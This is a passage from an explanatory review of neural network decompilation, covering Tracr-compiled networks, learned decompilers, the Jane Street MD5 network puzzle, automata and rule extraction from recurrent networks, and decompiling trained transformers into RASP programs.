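The trained weights look much more like ordinary ones than Tracr's, which are mostly zero. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare tools that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits people had found by hand, had not shown which was better.

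The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the networks, though. They trained them until the swaps worked perfectly, which left very small gradients, and they suggest this is one reason the gradient-based tools did badly. Lindner and colleagues had warned about this kind of misleading failure. There is also some doubt about the answer key, because setting components outside the supposed circuit to zero changed the output, although replacing them with their averages did not. Each network also runs only one small algorithm, so it has too few features to need superposition.

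Networks with known algorithms can also be used to calibrate a test that compares networks without identifying their algorithms. For *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Using Gupta and colleagues' method, they made 100 varied networks from each program and measured how similar the networks' activations were. On a scale where 1 means the test can't distinguish two groups of networks, the different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. The test could therefore detect differences among the sorting programs as well as the larger difference between sorting and counting.

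### Learning to reverse the compiler

In *Inverse Tracr*, a master's thesis at Cambridge, Baker (2023) trained decompilers on compiled networks and tested how well they worked as the networks became less artificial. The first set of networks came directly from Tracr. Those in the second set had compressed residual streams. For the third, Baker trained every weight from a random start, but made each layer copy the output of the matching layer in a compiled network.

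| Networks | Program tokens correct | Programs with over 90% of tokens correct | Programs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from Tracr | 73.0% | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| Compressed | 66.4% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained to copy Tracr's | 60.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Baker found the last row's 60% impressive for networks trained from scratch. But programs follow a fixed format, so a decompiler can get some tokens right without learning much from the weights, and the other columns show that almost none of these programs came out nearly right. The drop from row to row is also hard to explain, because the decompiler had about 900,000 examples of plain Tracr networks but only 71,000 of the third kind, which took far more resources to make.

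Many errors involved element-wise steps. Tracr can merge two such steps into one MLP, and the decompiler then tended to report only one. It also confused functions that do similar things. The scoring was also harsh, since leaving out one line shifted all the later lines and made them count as wrong.

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* reports much better results from 533,000 pairs. Its decompiler, which writes each program one token at a time, reproduced 26% of the test programs exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same as the original. These results aren't directly comparable with Baker's, because the programs had only 5 to 12 lines while Baker's had 15, and Baker's decompiler predicted all the tokens at once. One would expect the gap between 26% and 73% if a program's exact wording often can't be recovered from the weights.

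However, the decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile, which rules out using it on a large language model. Even a correct result could take a person several minutes to understand. Langosco and colleagues also trained a model to write RASP from weights, and according to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, they used the same general approach to detect trojans (planted hidden behaviours) in image classifiers.

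One way around the gap between compiled and trained networks is to restrict the training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained a modified transformer that a fixed procedure can convert into a Python program with identical behaviour. A programmer can set breakpoints in the program with an ordinary debugger. This works only for networks trained under those restrictions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* later extracted short programs from ordinarily trained transformers.

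### Language models as compilers

Someone has to write the RASP program that Tracr compiles, and in 2024 language models were bad at it. Thurnherr and Scheurer found that GPT-4 Turbo wrote 56% of 101 test programs correctly in RASP, compared with 96% in Python. By late 2026 the best models could skip RASP and write the weights directly, as GPT-6 Astra did for the game Breakout.

Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*. For each task, they had Claude Opus 5.5 write code that sets a transformer's weights without any training. The model received a score after each attempt and could revise its code, usually for 30 to 50 rounds. They ran it twice on each of 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, and each of the 26 networks got all 2,000 new examples right.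 The model typically produced a working network early and used the remaining rounds to shrink it. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 parameters.

It usually translated a textbook algorithm. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one network repeatedly replaces the pair with their difference and the smaller of the two. From 12 and 18 this gives (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and then (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Three ReLU neurons carry out one replacement, and the network contains 1,000 copies of them in a row because it can't repeat one copy as many times as a pair needs. The tests used three-digit numbers, and 998 and 999 need exactly 1,000 replacements. Larger numbers can need more, so unlike the algorithm, the network does not work for all numbers.

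Mehta and colleagues also tested whether the networks were understandable. One session of the model described a finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session had to rebuild it from that text. Every rebuilt algorithmic network was perfect on new examples. The rebuilt networks averaged 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while those built by a session that knew the task but had no description were about 2,000 times as large. The descriptions must therefore have conveyed much about the mechanism, not just the task.

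This comes close to perfect decompilation for networks, but these networks started out as short algorithms. For tasks with no known algorithm, the model had to make up rules. Its best network for judging whether a film review is positive used 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that counts positive words after "not" as negative, and it performed reasonably well. The networks for recognising paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

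Others have written networks by hand for different purposes. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. It also describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra wrote a Go-playing network with about 1.5 million parameters.

### The Jane Street puzzle

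In all these cases the researchers knew which program was in the weights. The trading firm Jane Street instead published a network with all its weights, without saying what it computed, and invited people to work it out. The network took a piece of text and returned a number, which was 0 for nearly every input, including the example, "vegetable dog". The firm's account follows one solver, a university student called Alex.

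Alex began at the end of the network, as the puzzle suggested. All the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have set them by hand. The second-to-last layer held three copies of a 16-byte value v, each compared with a fixed value x, and the last layer combined them. For each byte, it calculated

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

If v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is larger by one, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and every other difference also gives 0. The last layer added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so the network returned 1 only if all 16 bytes matched. Alex could read x directly from the weights, but still had to find out how the network calculated v from the text.

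The network had about 2,500 linear layers, and hours of tracing connections by hand produced nothing. Alex then stopped trying to understand the network and instead converted it into a set of equations, using a solver to search for an input that gave 1. The solver ran without finishing, so Alex simplified the network, much as an optimising compiler simplifies code. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the nodes only passed a value on, and Alex could merge these with their neighbours. Alex could also remove the ReLU from any node whose incoming weights were all positive, because it never had any effect. Two nodes with the same inputs could be combined into one.

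These steps reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next Alex worked out the largest value each node could reach. Many could only be 0 or 1, which made it practical to use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values meeting a list of conditions. After a day the SAT solver had cut the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it made no further progress.

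Alex reasoned that the puzzle had to be solvable even though a solver couldn't break it, so its designer had probably chosen a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The best-known examples are hash functions, which turn any text into a short, scrambled-looking value. The layer widths also repeated in 32 identical stretches, and according to ChatGPT, most common hash functions work in 32 blocks. Alex ran some text through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with several common hashes of the same text, and found that the MD5 hash matched.

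Knowing that the program was MD5 made the network much easier to read. Alex recorded the values that each variable takes in an ordinary MD5 program, then searched the network for the same values to find which neurons held which variable. This work also showed that for text longer than 32 characters, the network stored the length wrongly and returned a value different from MD5's, because of an unintended bug. The first comparison used short text, so it could not have revealed this.

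None of it gave Alex the input, because a hash is hard to reverse even with the source code. The puzzle's makers had hinted that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space. Alex had already tried pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list turned out to contain both words of the answer.

Simplifying the network helped by showing how much of it was only wiring. But Alex identified the program by recognising it, which was possible because the program was famous and anyone could run the network to check a guess. Ahmed tested what happens when a reader can't count on either advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 received, as plain text, all the weights of small trained image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. It couldn't run them or use any tools.

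For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the model named the dataset correctly and pointed to real evidence: the last layer's weights separate the four vehicle outputs from the six animal outputs. When Ahmed moved the vehicles to different outputs, the model still found the group of four, but it named the outputs in the usual CIFAR-10 order, so every class name it gave for those four was wrong. Given a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, it described photographs of animals. It also guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, after Ahmed had scrambled the weights and the network no longer worked. Most of these were single runs, but the errors all favoured a dataset very familiar to the model.

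## Extracting automata and rules from trained networks

Alex had to recognise the Jane Street network's program, but for some networks a procedure can extract the program. Researchers have worked on such procedures since around 1990, mostly for recurrent networks, which contain a loop, unlike a transformer's forward pass.

### Finite automata and recurrent networks

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. To specify one, a programmer lists the states, picks a start state, marks some states as accepting, and fills in a table with the next state for every combination of state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if it finishes in an accepting state. This one accepts strings with an odd number of 1s:

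| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | no |
| Odd | Odd | Even | yes |

Given 1101, it moves to Odd, Even, Even and Odd, so it accepts the string. Automata can recognise only certain sets of strings, called regular languages. Balanced parentheses are not regular, because nesting can go deeper than any fixed number of states can track.

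A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time. It keeps a vector of activations, the hidden state h, and updates it with the same weights at every step:

h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

Here x<sub>t</sub> is the current symbol, and a second function turns the hidden state into an answer. The function f acts as the automaton's table, but h is a list of decimal numbers that can take far more values than a small automaton has states. To extract an automaton, researchers must sort the hidden states into a few groups that the network treats alike.

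### Reading states from clusters

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, noticed that a trained network's hidden states tend to bunch together. They supposed that the bunches correspond to the states of an automaton the network has learned. Their method has five steps:

1. Divide each neuron's range, which runs from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This cuts the space of hidden states into boxes.
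2. Start in the box that contains the initial hidden state, feed in each symbol, and note which box the network reaches.
3. Make each newly reached box a state of the automaton, and continue from the first hidden state that landed there.
4. Stop when no symbol leads to a new box.
5. Merge any states that no further input could tell apart, using a standard algorithm.

In their worked example, two neurons with three intervals each give nine boxes, and the search reaches six of them. After merging, the automaton accepts exactly the strings without three 0s in a row.

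The extracted automaton can depend on q. Omlin and Giles extracted three different automata from one network by setting q to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They recommend choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training strings.

To test that rule, they trained networks on strings labelled by a random ten-state automaton. With 1,000 training strings, the networks misclassified 4.6% of random strings 1,000 symbols long, while the smallest consistent automata misclassified only 0.02%. This is probably because small errors in a network's hidden state build up over a long string, whereas an automaton's states are exact. The rule therefore works very well for learning the language, but it is less suited to describing the network. A decompiler should reproduce the binary's bugs, and this rule selects the smallest consistent automaton whether or not the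 network follows it.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen had already criticized earlier versions of this approach in *Fool's Gold*, arguing that the automaton can be a product of how the observer divides up a continuous space. Two states of an automaton are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input, and two hidden states in one box need not meet that condition. Kolen ran a three-neuron recurrent network from 1,000 starting points, all within a distance of 0.01. After 50 steps, they had spread across the whole region the network can reach. In such a network, using smaller boxes only delays the point at which hidden states from the same box behave differently.

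Kolen's other example is a white dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is in the right half of the circle or "l" if it is in the left. The record shows runs of r's, each followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length. Together, the records from wheels with many different speeds form a language in which the lengths of the two runs can differ by at most one symbol. No finite automaton can recognise this language. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce a language that needs a still more powerful type of grammar.

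The wheel example depends on both pooling and dividing the circle. A single wheel produces at most three kinds of sentence, which an automaton could handle. The first example is harder to dismiss because a trained network isn't guaranteed to keep nearby hidden states together.

Casey (1996) gave the main reply in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proving that a recurrent network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the states of the smallest automaton for that computation. In such networks, the groups exist whether or not an observer finds them. But the theorem doesn't establish whether a given network is performing a finite-state computation, and some networks aren't. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe recurrent networks that learned to predict languages no finite automaton can process.

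In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) watched the groups form during training. They trained a 100-neuron recurrent network on the parity task from the table above, using every string of up to ten symbols. After each pass through the data, they extracted an automaton, treating two strings as the same state only if they produced the same activations. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for every string, as if the network were memorising. Then states merged until the automaton was finite, and the network began to answer correctly on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

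All 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every future output in the task, the condition Kolen said extraction methods ignored. Van Rossem and Saxe attribute the merging to nearby hidden states producing similar outputs. If the network already gives the right answer for one string, moving another string's hidden state towards that string's is sometimes the quickest way to reduce the error. Merging required enough training data and small initial weights. Without them, the network kept its tree and did no better than chance on long strings.

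### Learning an automaton by asking questions

L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns an automaton without access to hidden states by putting two kinds of query to a teacher. In a membership query, it asks whether a particular string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes an automaton, and the teacher either accepts it or returns a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

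Suppose the teacher accepts strings with an odd number of 1s. L* first queries the empty string and then each one-symbol string. The string 1 gets a different answer from the empty string, so it must lead to a new state, and L* next queries the strings that extend it by one symbol.

| String | In the language? | State it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | A |
| 0 | no | A |
| 1 | yes | B (new) |
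| 10 | yes | B |
| 11 | no | A |

The table now gives the next state for each symbol from each state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches between A and B. L* proposes this two-state automaton, the teacher finds no error, and the algorithm returns it after five membership queries and one equivalence query.

For other languages, L*'s first proposal needs correcting. If the language is every string without three 0s in a row, the empty string, 0 and 1 all belong to it, so L* first proposes a single state that accepts everything. The teacher returns 000 as a counterexample. L* then compares strings by whether they belong to the language once certain endings are added, which separates a string that ends in 0 from one that doesn't.

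Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who later introduced RASP, use a trained network as the teacher in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). They answer membership queries by running the network. Equivalence queries are harder because nobody can run the network on every string.

They therefore build a second, rough automaton by grouping the hidden states, starting with all of them in one group. When this automaton disagrees with L*'s proposal about a string, they run the network on that string. If L* is wrong, the string becomes a counterexample. If the rough automaton is wrong, they split one group in two. This partly answers Kolen, because nobody chooses the divisions in advance and a concrete input justifies every split. Agreement between the two automata still doesn't prove that either matches the network.

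Weiss and colleagues' method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven small benchmark languages. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, later reported faithful automata for the same languages with a different method. On networks trained on random ten-state languages, Weiss and colleagues generally obtained small, accurate automata within 30 seconds. Omlin and Giles's box method couldn't produce a complete automaton in 1,000 seconds, because even two intervals per neuron gave 2<sup>50</sup> boxes for the smallest network.

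### Errors in networks that passed their tests

Weiss and colleagues trained one network to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction method found that the network also accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @ sign. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no errors.

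Another network had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of letters and parentheses. Each automaton that L* proposed handled parentheses nested up to a certain depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Then the method returned an unbalanced string that the network accepted. The network had learned peculiarities of its training data instead of the rule that parentheses must balance.

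Decompilation failed in the email case. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. But the search for a simple description still showed that the network hadn't learned the simple program its test score suggested. Similarly, a software analyst can find a bug without recovering the source code.

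### KBANN and TREPAN

Other researchers worked on networks that classify fixed lists of properties instead of strings. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN (knowledge-based artificial neural networks), which compiles rules into a network, trains it, and extracts revised rules from the trained network.

To encode the rule "A if B and C", KBANN creates a unit for A, gives its inputs B and C weights of 4, and subtracts 6 from their weighted sum. When both inputs are on, the result is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which the unit's S-shaped activation function turns into 0.88, or roughly "true". When only one is on, the result is −2 and the output is 0.12. KBANN also connects inputs that the rule doesn't mention, with weights near zero, so that training can use them.

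Suppose training then leaves B and C with weights of 4.1 and 3.9 and raises the weight of an unmentioned input, E, to 4.0. The extraction step groups similar weights and replaces them with their average, here 4. Any two of the three inputs now give a total of 2, while one alone gives −2. The revised rule is therefore "A if at least two of B, C and E".

This is the closest of these early methods to a compiler and decompiler, because it reads the rule from the weights. It works only if each unit keeps its original meaning during training, and that assumption can fail. In Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network, even limited training changed how the network stored a variable. Omlin and Giles proposed a similar cycle for recurrent networks, in which a researcher would repeatedly insert a partial automaton, train the network and extract a better one.

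TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Shavlik introduced in 1996, builds a decision tree from a network's outputs without examining its weights. The tree is a series of questions about the input that ends in a classification. TREPAN uses the network as an oracle to label made-up inputs, so the tree can keep growing after the real examples run out. In *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a study of a network that forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark, TREPAN's tree predicted as accurately as the network.

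However, equal accuracy is weak evidence that a tree matches the network, since two forecasters who are each right 60% of the time might be right on different days. Even a tree that agreed with the network on every day tested could reach its answers in a different way.

### Recovering the mechanism or imitating the behaviour

TREPAN and L* both model a network's behaviour. Weiss and colleagues use hidden states only to find counterexamples. Their automaton comes from L*, which always proposes the smallest automaton that fits the answers so far. On van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, a successful run of L* would return two states, but the network itself had many more, because some strings that give the same outputs under every continuation never merged into one state. The two-state automaton would be enough to predict the network's answers, but anyone planning to edit its activations would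 need to know about the duplicate states.

Clustering recovers more of the mechanism because each state stands for a region that the network's activations pass through. But it gives only a table of which region follows which. It doesn't explain how the weights carry out a transition, as KBANN's extraction does one unit at a time.

Much of the work in this field aims only to imitate the network. Jacobsson's 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defines the task as finding models that "mimic the network to a satisfactory degree" and are easier to understand. Kolen accepted this when an engineer uses the network only to design an automaton and then discards the network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits small automata to the choices of a recurrent network that makes decisions with incomplete information,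 partly because automata are easier to verify. A few mismatches matter little if the automaton replaces the network, but a network that stays in use may behave in ways that verifying the automaton didn't cover.

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) builds a step-by-step model that approximates the transformer, then applies L* to that model. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that this model is a separately trained recurrent network, so the automaton matches that network's internal states rather than the transformer's. The second paper instead queries the transformer directly to extract Moore machines, which are automata with an output for every state. This avoids the intermediate network, but the answers to queries still show only what the transformer computes, not how it computes it.

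### From recurrent networks to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) went further than extracting a table of states with MIPS, a system that turns a small recurrent network into a Python program. It first searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly, then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights. Next it checks whether the hidden states form clusters that could stand for bits, or a regular grid that could stand for whole numbers. Finally, it looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the updates.

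On a network that adds two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, enough for two bits. There are 24 ways to assign two-bit labels to four clusters, and MIPS tries them all and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The core of the result is:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, b is the carry, and a is the digit to write down. The `^` operation gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the addition method taught in school, but a reader has to work that out because the variable names are as uninformative as Ghidra's iVar1. Michaud and colleagues used a program verifier to confirm that the code adds any two binary numbers.

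Changing the coordinates makes the extracted program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers it has received, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483, in which every variable mixed several others. With the step, each of five variables held one of the last five numbers. Both programs compute the same sums, just as the tidy and rotated weights in the maximum example compute the same result.

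MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, where solving a task meant producing a program that was right every time. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's latest language model in January 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's models. The choice of tasks also favoured MIPS in one respect, because the researchers dropped any that their networks couldn't learn perfectly.

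In some of the failures, noise put a few wrong entries in the table of updates. A person could still have guessed the formula, but MIPS requires an exact fit. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network used continuous quantities rather than a finite set of states. MIPS also recovered addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, although a small automaton can do each of these. So even when a simple program can do a task, a network's version may be hard to extract.

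### Proving an extracted program correct

The strongest results so far are in *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026). Its recurrent networks move a pointer over a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time, as a person does sums on squared paper. The training data record what an expert program read, wrote and did next, but not its internal states. After training on numbers of at most three digits, some networks added 5,000-digit numbers, matching the expert for about 50 million steps in a row.

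The main networks have no nonlinear functions between steps. Each symbol has its own matrix, and the network multiplies the hidden state by the matrix for each symbol it reads. For parity, the matrix for 0 could leave two entries of the hidden state unchanged, and the matrix for 1 could swap them. One version turns the matrix entries into probabilities of moving from state to state, so a reader can extract an automaton by taking the most likely move from each state for each symbol.

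For the other version, Papazov and colleagues group hidden states that lie within a small distance of each other. They then merge groups until every pair of state and symbol has a single next state. If they reach a contradiction, they halve the distance and start again. The observer therefore doesn't pick the final size of the groups, the choice Kolen objected to.

The researchers proved eight extracted automata equivalent to the expert programs on inputs of any length, using proofs that GPT-6 Astra wrote and the researchers checked. The programs covered binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and an interpreter that can run any program for a simple theoretical computer. Testing could not have established this equivalence. The researchers built a 14-state automaton that matches the expert program on every binary addition of up to three digits but stops too early on some longer ones.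 They also proved that no general procedure can calculate how long the test inputs would have to be.

The proofs apply to the automata, and extending them to the networks requires a further assumption, such as that no future input will take the hidden state outside the extracted pattern of transitions. In one experiment the pattern stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. An engineer who needs certainty would have to run the automaton instead of the network.

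### Transformers treated as automata

Kolen's worry also applies to transformers. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on symbols from a random process with four hidden states. X sorted the activations into four clusters, estimated how often each cluster followed another, and measured how far these estimates were from the true probabilities, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

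| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the clearest case, an untrained network did almost as well as a trained one. Its activations depended on the input symbols, which reveal the state, so clustering found structure that came from the data rather than from anything the network had learned. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case.

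Interventions gave better evidence that the trained transformers used the clusters. In the clearest case, X replaced an activation with the average activation for a chosen state. This reduced the gap between the transformer's prediction and the correct one for that state from 0.785 to 0.323. Inserting the average for a wrong state raised the gap to 0.938. When the symbols barely revealed the state, the interventions had almost no state-specific effect.

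Van Rossem and Saxe also looked for merging states in a one-layer transformer that learned modular subtraction. They found no clear merging in its hidden activations, although its attention patterns did merge. A transformer has no update that could return it to an earlier state, so they doubt that automata describe transformers as well as they describe recurrent networks.

State-space models, a newer family of sequence models, update a hidden state step by step. But Papazov and colleagues note that diagonal ones, which update each entry of that state separately, are limited in what they can track, as are standard transformers. For transformers, RASP may be a better target language than automata because its operations mirror those of the architecture.

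## Decompiling trained transformers into short programs

Until recently, nobody could extract RASP programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. *Decompiling Transformers*, by Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, presents a method that often can, at least for small networks. Their full account, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, starts from the conjecture that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on it will also perform correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training, which is called length generalization. If this happens because the transformer has learned the program, it should be possible to recover the program from the weights.

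### Translating the network exactly

The first step translates a GPT-2-style transformer into D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect that follows the arithmetic of real attention. Its `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and its `aggregate` turns the scores into proportions. `project` converts a variable into scores for the next token.

Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. For each position, `token` holds a list with a 1 in the slot for that position's token and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` does the same for the position's number. GPT-2 looks up a vector for the token and another for the position, and adds them. An attention head then multiplies a query from one position by a key from another. Each is the sum of a token part and a position part, so their product expands like (a + b)(c + d) into four terms: token with token, token with position,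 position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a `select` line with its own matrix, calculated from the weights.

The head's output also splits into an average of tokens and an average of positions, and each becomes a new variable. Later heads split these again. Each variable therefore stands for one path through the network, such as token information that passed through one head in layer 1 and another in layer 3. The rows and columns of most matrices now correspond to known tokens or positions, so a reader doesn't have to work out what directions in the residual stream mean. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change these matrices, because the rotation cancels out in the product of the weights.

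Layer normalization complicates this. Before each attention or MLP layer, GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so one path's contribution depends on all the others. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor. They prove that when this is exactly true, the D-RASP program computes the same outputs as the transformer. The assumption is plausible, since earlier researchers had fine-tuned trained language models to use a constant divisor with little loss of performance.

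The program for a network with one layer and one head has 13 lines, while the program for one with four layers of four heads has 16,201,616. In each layer of the larger network, the heads produce four new variables from each existing one, and splitting the MLP into single-input pieces doubles the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold. Nearly all the lines are in the last layer, where each of the four heads compares every pair of the 2,000 variables available by then.

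### Cutting the program down

The second step looks for a small part of this program that behaves like the whole. Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection. Closing a gate replaces the information passing through it with a constant that is the same for every input. They train the gates to minimise

difference from the original predictions + λ × (number of open gates)

where a larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate program. They never write out all 16 million lines. They first prune connections between whole components, then the separate paths within the surviving connections, and finally the `select` terms. During this step they also train the constants that replace the divisors in layer normalization.

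They then try to replace what remains with primitives, which are simple operations from a prepared library. A learned matrix might become "the same token" or "one position earlier", and an MLP might become "keep only the largest entry". They keep a replacement only if the program still matches the network closely enough. If no primitive fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers. If none fits an MLP, they show a person examples of its inputs and outputs.

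Primitives replaced only 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLP operations in the published programs, so even a short program can contain a lot to read. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, but the first includes a matrix with a row and column for each of about 150 numbers. The matrix is readable only because its scores follow a clear pattern and are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one.

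### A program for copying

One network learned to copy a list of numbers in which none appears twice. Leaving out some special cases for marker tokens, its program is:

```
1. s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
2. a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
3. s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
4. a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
5. logits1 = project(inp=a2, op=(inp==out))
6. logits2 = project(op=(out==EOS))
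7. prediction = softmax(logits1 + logits2)
```

Suppose the input is 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, and the network has already written 14 and 23. Lines 1 and 2 record the previous token at each position, so `a1` is 23 at the position of the 6. Line 3 compares the current token, 23, with these records, and only the one at the 6 matches. Line 4 retrieves the 6, and line 5 gives it a high score as the next token. Line 6 adds a constant preference for EOS, the end marker, which takes effect when nothing is left to copy. A special case for the separator makes the copy begin with the first number.

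This is the induction mechanism that researchers had earlier worked out by hand, but the procedure found it automatically. The program gave the same output as the network on 94% of the test inputs. The program would fail on lists with repeated numbers, because line 3 would find two matches. When only pairs of neighbouring numbers had to be unique, a network learned to match on two tokens at once. An earlier checkpoint of that network did this by adding two `select` scores, while the final version used an MLP to combine three tokens into one variable. Both versions copied almost perfectly, so the mechanism kept changing after the network had learned to copy.

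Another program decides which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. It averages over all the tokens so far to get the fractions that are opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. It allows another opening bracket only if

opening fraction − closing fraction < 4 × start-marker fraction

Each string has exactly one start marker, so as the string grows, the marker's fraction shrinks at the same rate as the value of a single bracket. OpenAI's bracket circuit lacked this correction. The network that has it got 98.3% of strings of 101–150 symbols right.

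### Why a program covers every length

Circuit discovery often treats each component at each position as a separate node. A circuit for copying ten numbers would then need connections from the last position to every earlier one, because the number to copy could be at any of them. It would also have no node for an eleventh number. The program replaces all these connections with one rule, "find the position whose previous token equals the current token", which applies to a list of any length.

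Researchers can also draw a circuit whose nodes are whole attention heads, and it would apply to inputs of any length. But it shows only which heads matter and how they are connected. Researchers still have to work out, usually from examples, the rule that determines which position a head attends to.

A program also leaves out where in the network each operation happens. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks, from different random starting weights, to find the most frequent letter in a string. After pruning, the networks had seven different circuits, but all ten decompiled to the same three-line program: average the tokens, use each token's fraction as its score, and pick the highest. The four-layer network with the 16,201,616-line translation also decompiled to an equivalent three-line program. This helps someone who wants to know the algorithm, but someone who wanted to edit one of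 these networks would also need its circuit.

### Which networks had short programs

The networks had one, two or four layers and up to four heads per layer. Huang and colleagues trained them on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the network that generalized best to longer inputs, and sometimes others for comparison. They counted a decompilation as successful if some program matched the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

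| Tasks | Best network generalized in length? | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repeats. The formal languages are sets of strings that follow simple rules, such as containing an even number of a's. Three of the nine successes on formal languages were very easy because the program needs no attention. For example, in strings made of a's, then b's, c's, d's and e's, the current letter alone determines which letters may follow.

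Later simplification sometimes made a program less accurate. In one program, which finds the most common bit in each of three interleaved strings, adding primitives reduced the match with the network from 92% to 80%. Such a drop was unusual, and the final match averaged 95%.

### What a failed decompilation means

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the networks themselves. They think a network that doesn't generalize to longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of shortcuts, so there is no short program to find. Another possibility is that some of these networks do contain short programs and the method missed them.

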